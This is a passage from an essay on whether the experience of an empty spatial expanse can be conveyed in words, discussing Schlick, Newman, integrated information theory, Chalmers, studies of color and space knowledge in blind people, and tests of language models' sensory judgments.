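Structure can be communicated between almost any two beings, however different their senses. Schlick imagined trying to tell the number ten to a being with completely different sense organs. He could repeat any stimulus ten times. If each stimulus caused two sensations in the being, it would soon learn to count each pair as one.

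The American philosopher C. I. Lewis (not the David Lewis of the Vegemite example) had reached a similar position in *Mind and the World-Order* (1929). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* explains that he thought people understand each other because each can find in their own experience the "systems of orderly relations" that behavior indicates. Two people who agree that a hall is an empty expanse both expect to cross it without bumping into anything. For Lewis, this shared pattern is enough for understanding, even if the hall looks different to each of them.

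Schlick's argument is weaker than it first appears, because he admitted that content is inexpressible by definition. Defining content as whatever expression leaves out doesn't show that anything is left out once someone has stated the whole structure of an expanse. Schlick also thought it meaningless to say that two people have the same content, which makes it hard to say what the blind geometer lacks.

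Schlick had doubts of his own. He rewrote the first lecture twice, and in 1935 he told a colleague that he would probably not publish the book because its plan no longer matched his views. Livingston (2002), in *Husserl and Schlick on the logical form of experience*, argues that Schlick also had no fully coherent account of how anyone comes to know the structure of experience.

### Six numbers arranged like space

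The mathematician Max Newman raised a more damaging problem for purely structural knowledge. He was responding to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) first explained that two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that two members of one system stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the other's. For example, someone can map a group of people by drawing a dot for each person and joining the dots of those who know each other. The map and the group then have the same structure, even though dots don't resemble people and lines don't resemble acquaintance.

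The row of three cells from earlier has six spots, and its structure turns up somewhere unexpected:

| Spot | A | B | C | AB | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 30 |

If one spot lies strictly inside another, its number divides the other's. For example, A and B lie inside AB, and 2 and 3 divide 6. This holds for all nine such pairs and for no others. AB and BC overlap in B, just as the largest common factor of 6 and 15 is 3. Together they make up ABC, just as 30 is the smallest number that both 6 and 15 divide. Haun and Tononi's definition of distance also carries over. The smallest number in the table that both 2 and 3 divide is 6, whereas for 2 and 5 it is 30, so 5 is "farther" from 2 than 3 is.

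Presumably nobody thinks these six numbers feel extended. A reader who learned only that six things were related in this pattern could not tell whether the author was describing a strip of darkness or some arithmetic.

Newman's objection goes further, because the six things need not have anything to do with each other. If we assign one of the numbers to each of six songs, and say that one song is "inside" another when its number divides the other's, the songs have the structure too. Any collection with the right number of members has some relation that gives it whatever structure we choose. So if we say only that the parts of an experience stand in *some* relation that has a certain structure, we say how many parts there are and nothing else of importance.

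The natural reply is that the relation among the songs is artificial. Newman considered a version of this reply that allows only "real" relations, meaning those that are more than a list of pairs. He imagined four objects called a, α, β and γ, and a structure that links a to each of the other three but does not link those three to one another. Being denoted by letters of different alphabets is a real relation with this structure. It is a trivial relation, but to exclude it we would need to know which relations are important, and we can't judge that from a relation's pattern alone. Russell conceded the main point in a letter.

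If "overlap" in the spot axioms stands for some relation or other, the axioms fit suitably labeled songs as well as they fit space. If it means overlapping *in space*, they inform only readers who already know what that is. Newman concluded that Russell needed at least one relation that people know directly, such as being next to something. He also saw that once we admit people know one such thing directly, it becomes hard to explain why they can't know others in the same way. One of those others might be how a dark field looks.

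### A knot and its diagram

IIT seems especially vulnerable to this objection. Tononi and Boly hold that a cause-effect structure accounts for every property of an experience "with no additional ingredients", which leaves nothing of what Schlick called content. They are working on accounts of colors and sounds as well as space.

However, IIT specifies that its relations are overlaps among causes and effects, which a scientist could in principle check by manipulating the units. Numbering songs doesn't make them affect one another. Newman's objection therefore does not refute the claim that an experience of an expanse *is* a causal structure.

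Schlick thought that people can communicate structure, and Tononi and Boly think there is nothing but structure. Together, these claims seem to imply that people can communicate everything about an expanse, yet Tononi and Boly deny that a message is enough by itself.

The puzzle arises because "structure" has two senses. Schlick meant logical structure, which a sheet of music shares with a gramophone record of the same song. Tononi and Boly mean a structure that a system has only because its parts affect one another. A printed list of every spot in a dark field has the logical structure of the field, but the ink marks don't affect one another in this way. Tononi and Boly similarly say that present-day computers could be functionally equivalent to people without experiencing anything. If they are right, a computer could calculate every distinction and relation in a person's experience of darkness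 and still not experience darkness.

A knot shows how the two claims can fit together. A knot is only the way a rope passes over and under itself, and a good diagram can show every crossing, but nobody can tie up a boat with the diagram. Someone who has a rope can use the diagram to make the knot, just as a reader who has experienced space might use a description to imagine an expanse. Nora, who has never experienced space, is like someone with the diagram but no rope.

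Coordinates have the same limitation. An author could give every point in a dark field a pair of numbers, with (3, 5) next to (4, 5). A reader would recognize these as neighboring places only by taking the numbers as positions, because the same pairs could be the ages of children in two families. A reader who doesn't know how it feels for one place to be beside another can't learn this from the numbers.

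A structure might constitute a feeling even though reading its description doesn't produce that feeling. This protects IIT from the objection that its descriptions leave something out, but it also makes the theory harder to check. Nobody could tell from the full account of a causal structure alone that the structure was the feeling of space rather than warmth. Tononi and other proponents of IIT therefore have to argue from how well the account matches what people already find in their own experience.

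### Locating things or moving around

The mathematician Silvère Gangloff disputes that match. In *On the constitution of the concept of space* (2022), he argues that dividing the visual field into spots captures how a person locates objects in space, but not what space feels like. He compares the spots to a mathematical topology, which specifies which collections of points count as regions of a certain kind. Any set of objects can have a "discrete" topology, in which every collection counts, so by that standard, Gangloff says, we can think of anything as spatial.

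He also suspects that people who find spots on a blank white screen are applying a habit they learned from more meaningful scenes, where it matters which area contains something. They have forgotten learning it, so they mistake the spots for a basic feature of the experience.

Gangloff instead proposes that space is what allows movement. He imagines someone whose entire experience is pictures on a screen, which they can change with a remote control. Someone moving a slide under a microscope and someone playing a virtual-reality game are in a similar position, but only the player feels *in* the space. Gangloff thinks that depth comes from learning how the apparent size of things changes as they come within reach. When he lies down and looks at a plain blue sky, he can't tell how far away it is.

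Haun and Tononi could answer that space needs more order than a discrete topology provides. If every collection of cells in the row of three were a spot, A and C would form a spot of two cells, just as A and B do, so C would be no farther from A than B is. The answer is reasonable but depends on counting only unbroken stretches as spots. The four overlap properties alone do not require this, since in a longer row they would also hold if every collection counted. Haun and Tononi have to get the order from somewhere else, such as the connections between neighboring neurons.

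Movement seems a better explanation of depth than of extension. The sky looks wide to Gangloff even though he can't tell how far away it is, and people sitting still in a Ganzfeld said they were looking into infinity. Gangloff could reply that space depends on *possible* movement, and that someone sitting still is able to move. Since Haun and Tononi say they haven't explained depth, the two accounts may partly be about different things.

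### Saying what fills each point

Christopher Peacocke's notion of *scenario content*, introduced in the early 1990s and developed in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), offers another way to specify a spatial experience, without relying on spots or causal structures. The theorist first chooses a starting point in the perceiver's body, such as the center of the chest, and uses the body to define front and back, left and right, and up and down. The theorist then describes the light and states, for each point around the perceiver, whether there is a surface there and, if so, its color, texture and orientation. The result is a way of filling the space around a person, and the experience is accurate if that person's actual surroundings fit it.

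Perceivers don't need the theorist's concepts. A child can see a wall at a certain distance and angle without knowing about centimeters or degrees. Because nobody sees with perfect precision, the theorist can give a range of ways the space could be filled instead of a single one.

A complete specification of a kitchen would be very long. For a bright, empty scene, it would be something like "no surface at any point within range, and the same light from every direction". This is almost as short as "an empty expanse", and it can distinguish some experiences that the phrase does not. A specification would describe Metzger's flat wall as a surface at a certain distance, and the mist as a filling that grows denser farther away. If the distance seemed indefinite, the theorist would have to allow a wide range of fillings.

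Darkness is a harder case for scenario content. A person in a dark room doesn't see that there are no surfaces around, because the darkness could be hiding some. The experience fits almost any arrangement of unlit things, but so does what people see of the region behind their heads, which is nothing. Scenario content therefore also has to specify how darkness looks. Otherwise it can't distinguish seeing black from not seeing, as Cohen's observer who felt blind easily did.

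Peacocke added a second layer of content because a square on one corner can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond while every point stays the same. An empty field has no such figures, so this layer probably adds little there.

### Mirrored, doubled and stretched worlds

Scenario content specifies an experience by describing the surroundings that would make it accurate. In *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience*, David Chalmers asks whether everything might always have been the mirror image of how it looks, or twice as big as it looks, or stretched to twice its apparent width in one direction. These thought experiments suggest that the same spatial experience can occur in different surroundings.

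The puzzle about size is the easiest. Suppose a planet is just like Earth except that everything on it, including the people, is twice as big. Someone there looking at a "one-meter" ruler, which is two of our meters long, plausibly has the same experience as someone on Earth looking at an ordinary one-meter ruler. It would be strange to say that either of them was under an illusion. Chalmers concludes that experience does not directly present absolute sizes.

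Similarly, people in the mirrored world wear devices from birth that swap left and right in everything they sense and do, but their surroundings are also reversed. When a tree is on their right, they have the experience we have when a tree is on our left. Chalmers thinks both experiences are accurate.

Intuitions are less clear about the stretched world, so Chalmers uses a case from relativity. Measured from Earth, a planet passing us at 0.87 times the speed of light would be half its normal length in its direction of travel. Its inhabitants would call some things square that we would call oblong. But measured from their planet, Earth is contracted instead, so there is no good reason to say that only one side sees shapes correctly.

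Chalmers defends *spatial functionalism*, the view that words such as "left" and "one meter" refer to whatever normally causes certain experiences in us. If this is right, nobody can specify what an expanse is like from its physical dimensions alone, because the same experience could go with different dimensions. Nora also couldn't learn from functionalism what spatial words convey to other people, because it explains what the words refer to by mentioning experiences she lacks.

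In another respect, Chalmers's view helps those who hope to describe space completely. Haun and Tononi's overlaps don't capture the difference between left and right, but this may not be a gap in their account. Chalmers tentatively argues that left and right don't each have a distinctive feel, so if someone's whole experience were mirrored, along with all their memories and habits, it would be the same experience. If he is right, a description would have to include two opposite directions but not convey what leftness is like. The same goes for absolute size.

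He doesn't think this about everything in space. Seeing a square seems to him to differ in quality from seeing an oblong, as seeing red does from seeing green. A purely structural account would have to explain that difference through relations alone.

### Why color seems harder

If words convey structure, the experiences that resist description should be those without it, as Zoltan Jakab's *Ineffability of qualia* (2000) proposes. Jakab argues that many sensory experiences have no constituents and can indicate only that something is present.

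Metzinger and Walde explain in *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia* that Jakab counts something as a constituent of an experience only if people can discern it there and could also experience it without the rest. Orange has constituents, because people can discern red and yellow in it and see either one alone. Pure red has a hue, a brightness and a saturation, but these aren't constituents, because nobody can see a hue with no brightness at all. The instruction "imagine a blue triangle" works because the listener already connects "blue" and "triangle" with the right experiences.

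An empty expanse seems to pass Jakab's test, since a person can discern its left half and could presumably see a field of only that size. But an expanse breaks down only into smaller expanses, unlike orange, which breaks down into two other colors that a listener may know.

Metzinger and Walde object that even a complete account of an experience's structure would express only the structure, not the experience. Suppose that red consisted of two simpler experiences. If those had no parts, they would be as hard to express as red. If they had parts, the same question would arise about those parts, and so on without end. Metzinger and Walde assume that the parts have some content besides their relations, which Tononi and Boly deny. But their argument is a good one about what a description can do for a reader. It resembles Newman's, since at some point the reader has to know what the words stand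 for.

Metzinger and Walde's second objection comes from the Ganzfeld. Jakab treats pure red as something a person could experience by itself, but when red light fills the whole visual field, the color typically vanishes within three to six minutes. In Cohen's 1958 study, about 80% of reports after three minutes described a field with no color at all. Metzinger and Walde conclude that colors are aspects of larger wholes, which is well supported. They also conclude that conscious experience "seems to start on the object level", which goes too far. Observers who lost the color often still described a mist or a sea of light, so they still experienced an extended field, with no object in it. However, 5 of the 16 observers in Cohen's 1957 study stopped seeing altogether.

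Perhaps color only seems to have no parts. In *Why do qualia seem so simple and ineffable?* (2015), Daniel Dennett points out that music lovers and wine enthusiasts learn to pick out elements of what once seemed a single, unanalyzable quality. If human vision were as coarse as human smell, he suggests, a passing bird would make the whole sky go "all birdish" rather than appear at a particular place in it. On this view, space is easier to describe than color partly because we happen to perceive its parts more sharply.

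Researchers can study the structure of color experience by asking people how similar different colors look, without settling whether the experience has parts. They use the answers to build a *quality space*, a map that places similar experiences close together. *Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) describes how researchers compare such maps with brain activity. For example, researchers can work out which color a person is seeing from activity in two visual areas, V1 and V4, but only the activity in V4 matches the map of how similar the colors look. This suggests that V4 contributes to the experience of color and that V1 does not.

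Fleming and Shea warn that the existence of such a map doesn't show that an experience consists only of its relations to other experiences. A map and its mirror image also have exactly the same distances, so the distances can't distinguish them. If Chalmers is right about left and right, an account of spatial experience loses nothing by leaving out this difference. With color, the difference might matter a great deal, because two people could conceivably have matching maps with red and green swapped.

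The idea that people experience these relations has two versions. On the modest version, people experience only relations among things present in their experience. On the bolder version, the whole map affects how each experience feels, including the distant parts. Fleming and Shea compare this to the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is in relation to everywhere else on the screen. On the bolder version, if one flash of light were the only experience a creature could ever have, the flash would not look any particular color to it.

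These versions have different implications for a uniformly blue field. The field contains only one color, so comparing the blue with green or red means mentioning colors the viewer isn't seeing. On the modest version, those comparisons are not part of the experience. But the field's left, right and middle are all present at once, so describing how they are related is still describing what the viewer sees.

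## What can be learned about space and colour from words alone?

Locke's blind man is known only from an anecdote, and Mary is fictional. But many real people have learned color words without ever seeing a color, and psychologists have been testing what they know since the 1970s.

### A color wheel learned from conversation

In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, Marmor (1978) asked 48 college students to rank pairs of colour names by how similar the colours were. Sixteen had been totally blind from birth or early infancy, sixteen had lost their sight at around 15, and sixteen could see. Marmor used a statistical method to turn each group's rankings into a map, with similar colours close together. All three maps formed a colour wheel, with the nine names in roughly the order of the rainbow. The early-blind group's map differed only in swapping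 gold with yellow and purple with violet.

Few of the early-blind students seem to have worked out how colors relate from a diagram. Only five said they had thought of a rainbow or color wheel while ranking the pairs, and their rankings produced no better a wheel than the other students' did. The students remembered learning about color mainly from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress.

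The group's color wheel is neat, but its members disagreed a lot. The wheel accounted for 79% of the variation in the sighted students' rankings but only 44% in the early-blind students', and just 8% for one of them. An earlier experiment by Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had found almost no trace of a wheel among six people blind from birth, who only separated warm colors from cool ones. Marmor suspected that six people were too few to show the full range of what blind people know.

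Shepard and Cooper report more striking results for color-blind people in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*. These participants produced the full color circle when they ranked the color names, but the circle collapsed along the red-green dimension when they ranked the colors themselves. They had apparently learned from other people how red and green fit among the colors, even though they couldn't see much of the difference.

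Knowing which colors are alike is different from knowing why things have the colors they do. Judy Kim and colleagues tested this second kind of knowledge in blind and sighted people in 2021, as Barratt describes in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (2021). They asked 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people to name common colors for 54 objects, and to judge whether two objects of the same kind would be the same color. Both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, but not two books. They reasoned in the same way about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems used for power. Their explanations were also similar, and about half of each group attributed the colors of things like stop signs to cultural convention.

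Blind and sighted participants differed most clearly on simple facts. Only half of the blind participants said bananas were yellow, while nearly all of the sighted ones did. One might have expected a larger difference in guessing the colors of unfamiliar objects, which takes some understanding of what colors are for, than in recalling a fact that anyone can memorize.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues looked more closely at this kind of guessing in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). They asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colors various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. Both groups expected more colors on objects that benefit from being colorful. One blind participant explained that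 fairy-tale books are for children and colors grab a child's attention. Sighted people were more likely to mention a book they owned.

The blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for a second sighted group. So reasoning from an object's purpose produced most of the agreement found among sighted people, but sight still seemed to increase it.

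### Why white is cold

People can also pick up associations with color that nobody taught them. In a 2021 study by Armin Saysani and colleagues, 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people rated nine colors on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. The blind participants agreed less with one another, but their average ratings closely resembled those of the sighted group. Hauptman and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Saysani's team as evidence that blind and sighted people share knowledge of which colors are alike.

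van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, reanalyzed the 2021 ratings. They used a program that learns which words appear in similar contexts, and ran it on a large collection of American fiction. The associations it learned predicted both groups' ratings. One might guess that they came from phrases like "red hot coals", but deleting every sentence that contained both a color and the relevant adjective made no real difference. Deleting sentences with a linking word, such as "ice" for blue and cold, weakened the predictions substantially. Even a sentence about cold seaside air, with no color word in it, helped to move "blue" towards "cold".

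Some associations are weaker or missing without sight. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, asked people to match musical tones to colour names. People blind from birth made similar choices to sighted people, except that they didn't distinguish red from green. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but did not use colour when grouping them.

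A lack of acquaintance with colour may not explain all these differences. Researchers in Auckland found that adults who had lost their sight later in life organized colours by associations with temperature, much as adults blind from birth did. Young people blind from birth produced a colour map more like that of sighted people. Having once had an experience may therefore matter less than how people have talked and thought about it since.

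All of these tasks test knowledge of how colors are related to each other, to objects or to other qualities. Schlick would have called this structure, and he expected words to convey it. Marmor pointed out that if one of the early-blind students suddenly gained sight, they would know that orange lies between red and yellow, but not which of the colors in front of them was orange. The results therefore show that words can teach someone a great deal about color, but they don't show that the word "red" evokes in that person anything like what a sighted person experiences.

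### Do people born blind know what an expanse is?

Colour is the easier case to study because people perceive it only by sight. They perceive space through several senses, though some writers have denied that the senses other than sight are enough. In 1932 Marius von Senden, who had collected reports of people who gained sight through cataract operations, concluded that people born blind have no real awareness of space. He thought that touch gave them only one sensation after another, which they linked by the time and movement needed to get from one to the next. If he was right, they could not know what it is for a whole expanse to be present at once.

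The philosopher Gareth Evans replied in "Molyneux's Question", published posthumously in 1985, that a person can gather information bit by bit and still form a picture of many things existing at the same time. He also argued that experience gets its spatial content from its connection with action. Someone who hears a noise on the left is ready to turn or reach that way, as is someone who sees a flash there. People have only one body to move, so they have only one space to move it in, whichever sense they use.

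Experiments support Evans on the main point. In 1981 Barbara Landau, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke tested a girl of two and a half who had been blind from birth. After walking from one object to each of two others, she could find her way directly between those two, along a path she had never taken. She probably could not have done this if she had remembered only two separate series of sensations.

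Blind people's knowledge of space may still differ from sighted people's. Monica Gori and colleagues reported in 2014 that people blind from birth had great difficulty judging whether the second of three sounds was closer to the first or the third. They could tell about as well as sighted people which of two sounds was farther to one side. The task they struggled with requires comparing two distances, and Haun and Tononi think distances are a basic part of how an expanse feels. In another study, ten children who gained sight after years of blindness became significantly better at imagining spatial arrangements. Vision seems to help people think about space, even when they aren't looking at anything.

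Evans's reply also does not settle whether touch and movement ever provide an experience like that of a dark visual field. Someone can know that all the parts of a room exist at once without feeling them all at once. Still, a blind person who walks across an empty hall, hears its echo or stretches out both arms has experienced extended space. People born blind therefore cannot be used to test what a listener with no such experience, like Nora, would understand. They can be used to test only whether someone needs *visual* experience to understand the phrase "an empty expanse", and on the weaker version of the acquaintance claim, that experience may not be necessary.

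Someone who has never seen anything might understand "expanse" from experience but "dark" only from words. That person may have no more experience of black than sighted people have of the region behind their heads, although sighted people often imagine total blindness as permanent darkness.

### Seeing a shape for the first time

Spatial experience through sight and through touch might have so much in common that someone who knew one would immediately recognize the other. The Irish lawyer William Molyneux, whose wife was blind, wrote to Locke about a person born blind who can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If this person gained sight, could they tell by looking which was which? Molyneux and Locke thought not. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* explains that the question is usually taken to be about whether vision and touch share a spatial structure.

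Researchers from Project Prakash, which finds and treats blind children in India, tried to answer it with five patients aged 8 to 17. Four had been born with dense cataracts and one with clouded corneas. Before surgery they could tell light from dark but not one shape from another. Within two days of gaining sight in one eye, they did a matching task with 20 pairs of large, simple shapes. They felt or saw one shape and then had to pick it out from two.

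| First shape | Choice between two | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Felt | Felt | 98% |
| Seen | Seen | 92% |
| Felt | Seen | 58% |

Guessing would have given 50%, so they mostly failed to recognize by sight what they had just felt. The researchers later tested three of them again with new shapes. Without any training, the three had improved significantly, one of them after only five days.

This suggests that Molyneux and Locke were right about the first glimpse. However, the patients may not yet have seen the shapes properly. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* discusses an objection from the philosopher John Schwenkler, who points out that the patients could have matched one seen shape to another using simple features, such as the number of lines. They could then have done well on the visual task without seeing any three-dimensional shape to compare with the one they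 had felt.

The result has limited bearing on an empty expanse, which has no shapes to match. A child could fail to recognize a cube by sight and still find a wide, bright field familiar as space. These children may even have seen something like a Ganzfeld for years, since a dense cataract lets in light but blurs away everything else. They might have understood "a bright, empty expanse" better than many people with normal sight. The researchers were studying shapes and didn't ask about this.

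### Models that learn from text

A program that has processed only text seems a better stand-in for Nora, since it has no eyes, ears or hands. Large language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and the older ones learned only from text. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether such models could apply spatial words. They wrote small grids as rows of 0s with a single 1, and gave the models a few examples of which positions to call "left", "up" and so on.

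The largest model, a version of GPT-3, could often extend the words to grids it had not encountered. It also did fairly well when the researchers rotated all the directions together, but much worse when they assigned the words at random. This suggests it had learned how the words relate to one another and could apply the whole pattern to a new set of positions. However, by Newman's argument, such a pattern fits many things besides space.

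Language models can also approximate some human sensory judgments. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of pairs of colors, tones, tastes and other stimuli. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 for colors and 0.92 for pitch. The pitch ratings also reflected people's tendency to hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than notes slightly closer together. Agreement was much lower for taste (0.54 at best) and for timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute (0.42 at best).

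The colour result is weaker evidence than it seems. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples and gave the colours as codes for their amounts of red, green and blue. A simple calculation with these codes would show that some colours are closer than others. The colour data also came from a classic experiment that might have been in the models' training data. The pitch result is better evidence, because Marjieh and colleagues had collected those ratings recently and they could not have been in the training data.

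It is also unclear whether GPT-4's results show what can be learned from words alone. Marjieh and colleagues say its training included images, but they doubt that the images helped much, because GPT-4 improved on earlier models about as much for pitch as for color. Hauptman and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 their task about colorful objects, describe it as trained only on text. The version they used accepted only text, but it may still have been trained on images.

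Models that learned only from text are more informative. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues that recovered aspects of the structure of colour from text alone. But *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), which compared models' ratings of words with people's, concluded that language alone can provide knowledge of areas such as emotion but only "impoverished" knowledge involving the senses and movement. In 2025, Xu and colleagues also found that models agreed closely with people about features unrelated to the senses, but less closely about sensory and motor ones.

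Training on data other than text doesn't automatically close the gap between models and people. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), four GPT models rated how strongly people experience things through each sense. Larger models came closer to human ratings, but every model differed from people more than people differed from one another. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-4o, a later model designed to handle images and sound as well as text.

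*The Grounding Gap* tested 21 models, including some leading ones, on abstract concepts. When people list the properties of such concepts, they draw on bodily feelings and social situations as well as definitions. The models' lists consistently differed from people's by a large margin. The researchers also looked inside two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and found features that correspond to sensory experience, internal states and social life. So these two models contained some of the relevant distinctions but didn't use them as people do.

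These results concern particular tasks, and newer models may well do better. But as developers add images, sound and video to the training data of their leading models, better performance will be weaker evidence of what words alone can convey.

### Can two computers communicate meaning?

Suppose one computer describes an empty expanse to another, which then answers every question about the description correctly. Tononi and Boly would say no meaning has passed between the computers, because their theory holds that meaning is feeling and that present-day computers feel nothing.

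Tononi and Boly support this with a challenge they call "meaning in a box". Someone asleep dreams of a friend's face. For perhaps 30 milliseconds, some neurons are firing, others are silent, and the dreamer is doing nothing. Tononi and Boly ask what makes the dream about that friend, given only the neurons, their connections and their present state. They think IIT can explain this through the causal structure of the brain at that moment, whereas theories based on computation have to rely on what happened earlier, what might happen later, or how an observer would interpret the neurons.

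A functionalist, who holds that mental states are defined by what they do, can deny that meaning depends only on what is happening in the brain at that moment. A banknote's value comes from how people use it, so examining the paper for 30 milliseconds would not reveal it. Similarly, a dream may be about a friend partly because the dreamer has met that friend and would recognize them tomorrow. Functionalists can also point out that the connections between neurons are present during the dream and determine what the dreamer would do in other circumstances.

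Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill made a related argument in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022): much of a word's meaning comes from its role among other concepts, and language models probably capture important parts of this role. On this view, the second computer understands at least some of what "an empty expanse" means if it can infer that there is nothing to bump into, that a lamp would stand out, and that a crowded street is not one.

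This reply is convincing for words like "mortgage", where there is little to understand beyond the role. For "an empty expanse", it leaves two options open. Some functionalists would say that a system with all the right internal roles would also have the experience. Others could say that the computers share the meaning of the words but that neither knows what an expanse is like, much as Mary understands "red" in her room. Tononi and Boly reject both options, but their disagreement with the second group is partly about whether "meaning" should refer to the role or the feeling.

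We can't use a fluent description to decide between these views. Tononi and Boly accept that an unconscious computer could do whatever people do, so even a perfect account of a dark field would not count against their view. Functionalists expect a system with the right organization to produce such an account, but they can deny that every system that produces one has that organization. A language model could have learned the account from people who wrote about looking into a dark field.

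When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its estimate of how many colors an instruction manual has, its answer began "Most I've seen". People use this phrase when they are drawing on firsthand experience, and GPT-4 presumably learned it from them.

One could try to remove this contamination by training a model on text without any descriptions of what space is like, much as van Paridon and Lupyan deleted sentences about ice. If the model then described the feeling of an expanse unprompted, it would be harder to explain the description as a repetition of its training text. Such a filter might be feasible for color, but for space it would have to catch every "here", "inside" and "far away", as well as phrases like "a close friend" and "a high price", and there might not be enough text left to learn a language from.
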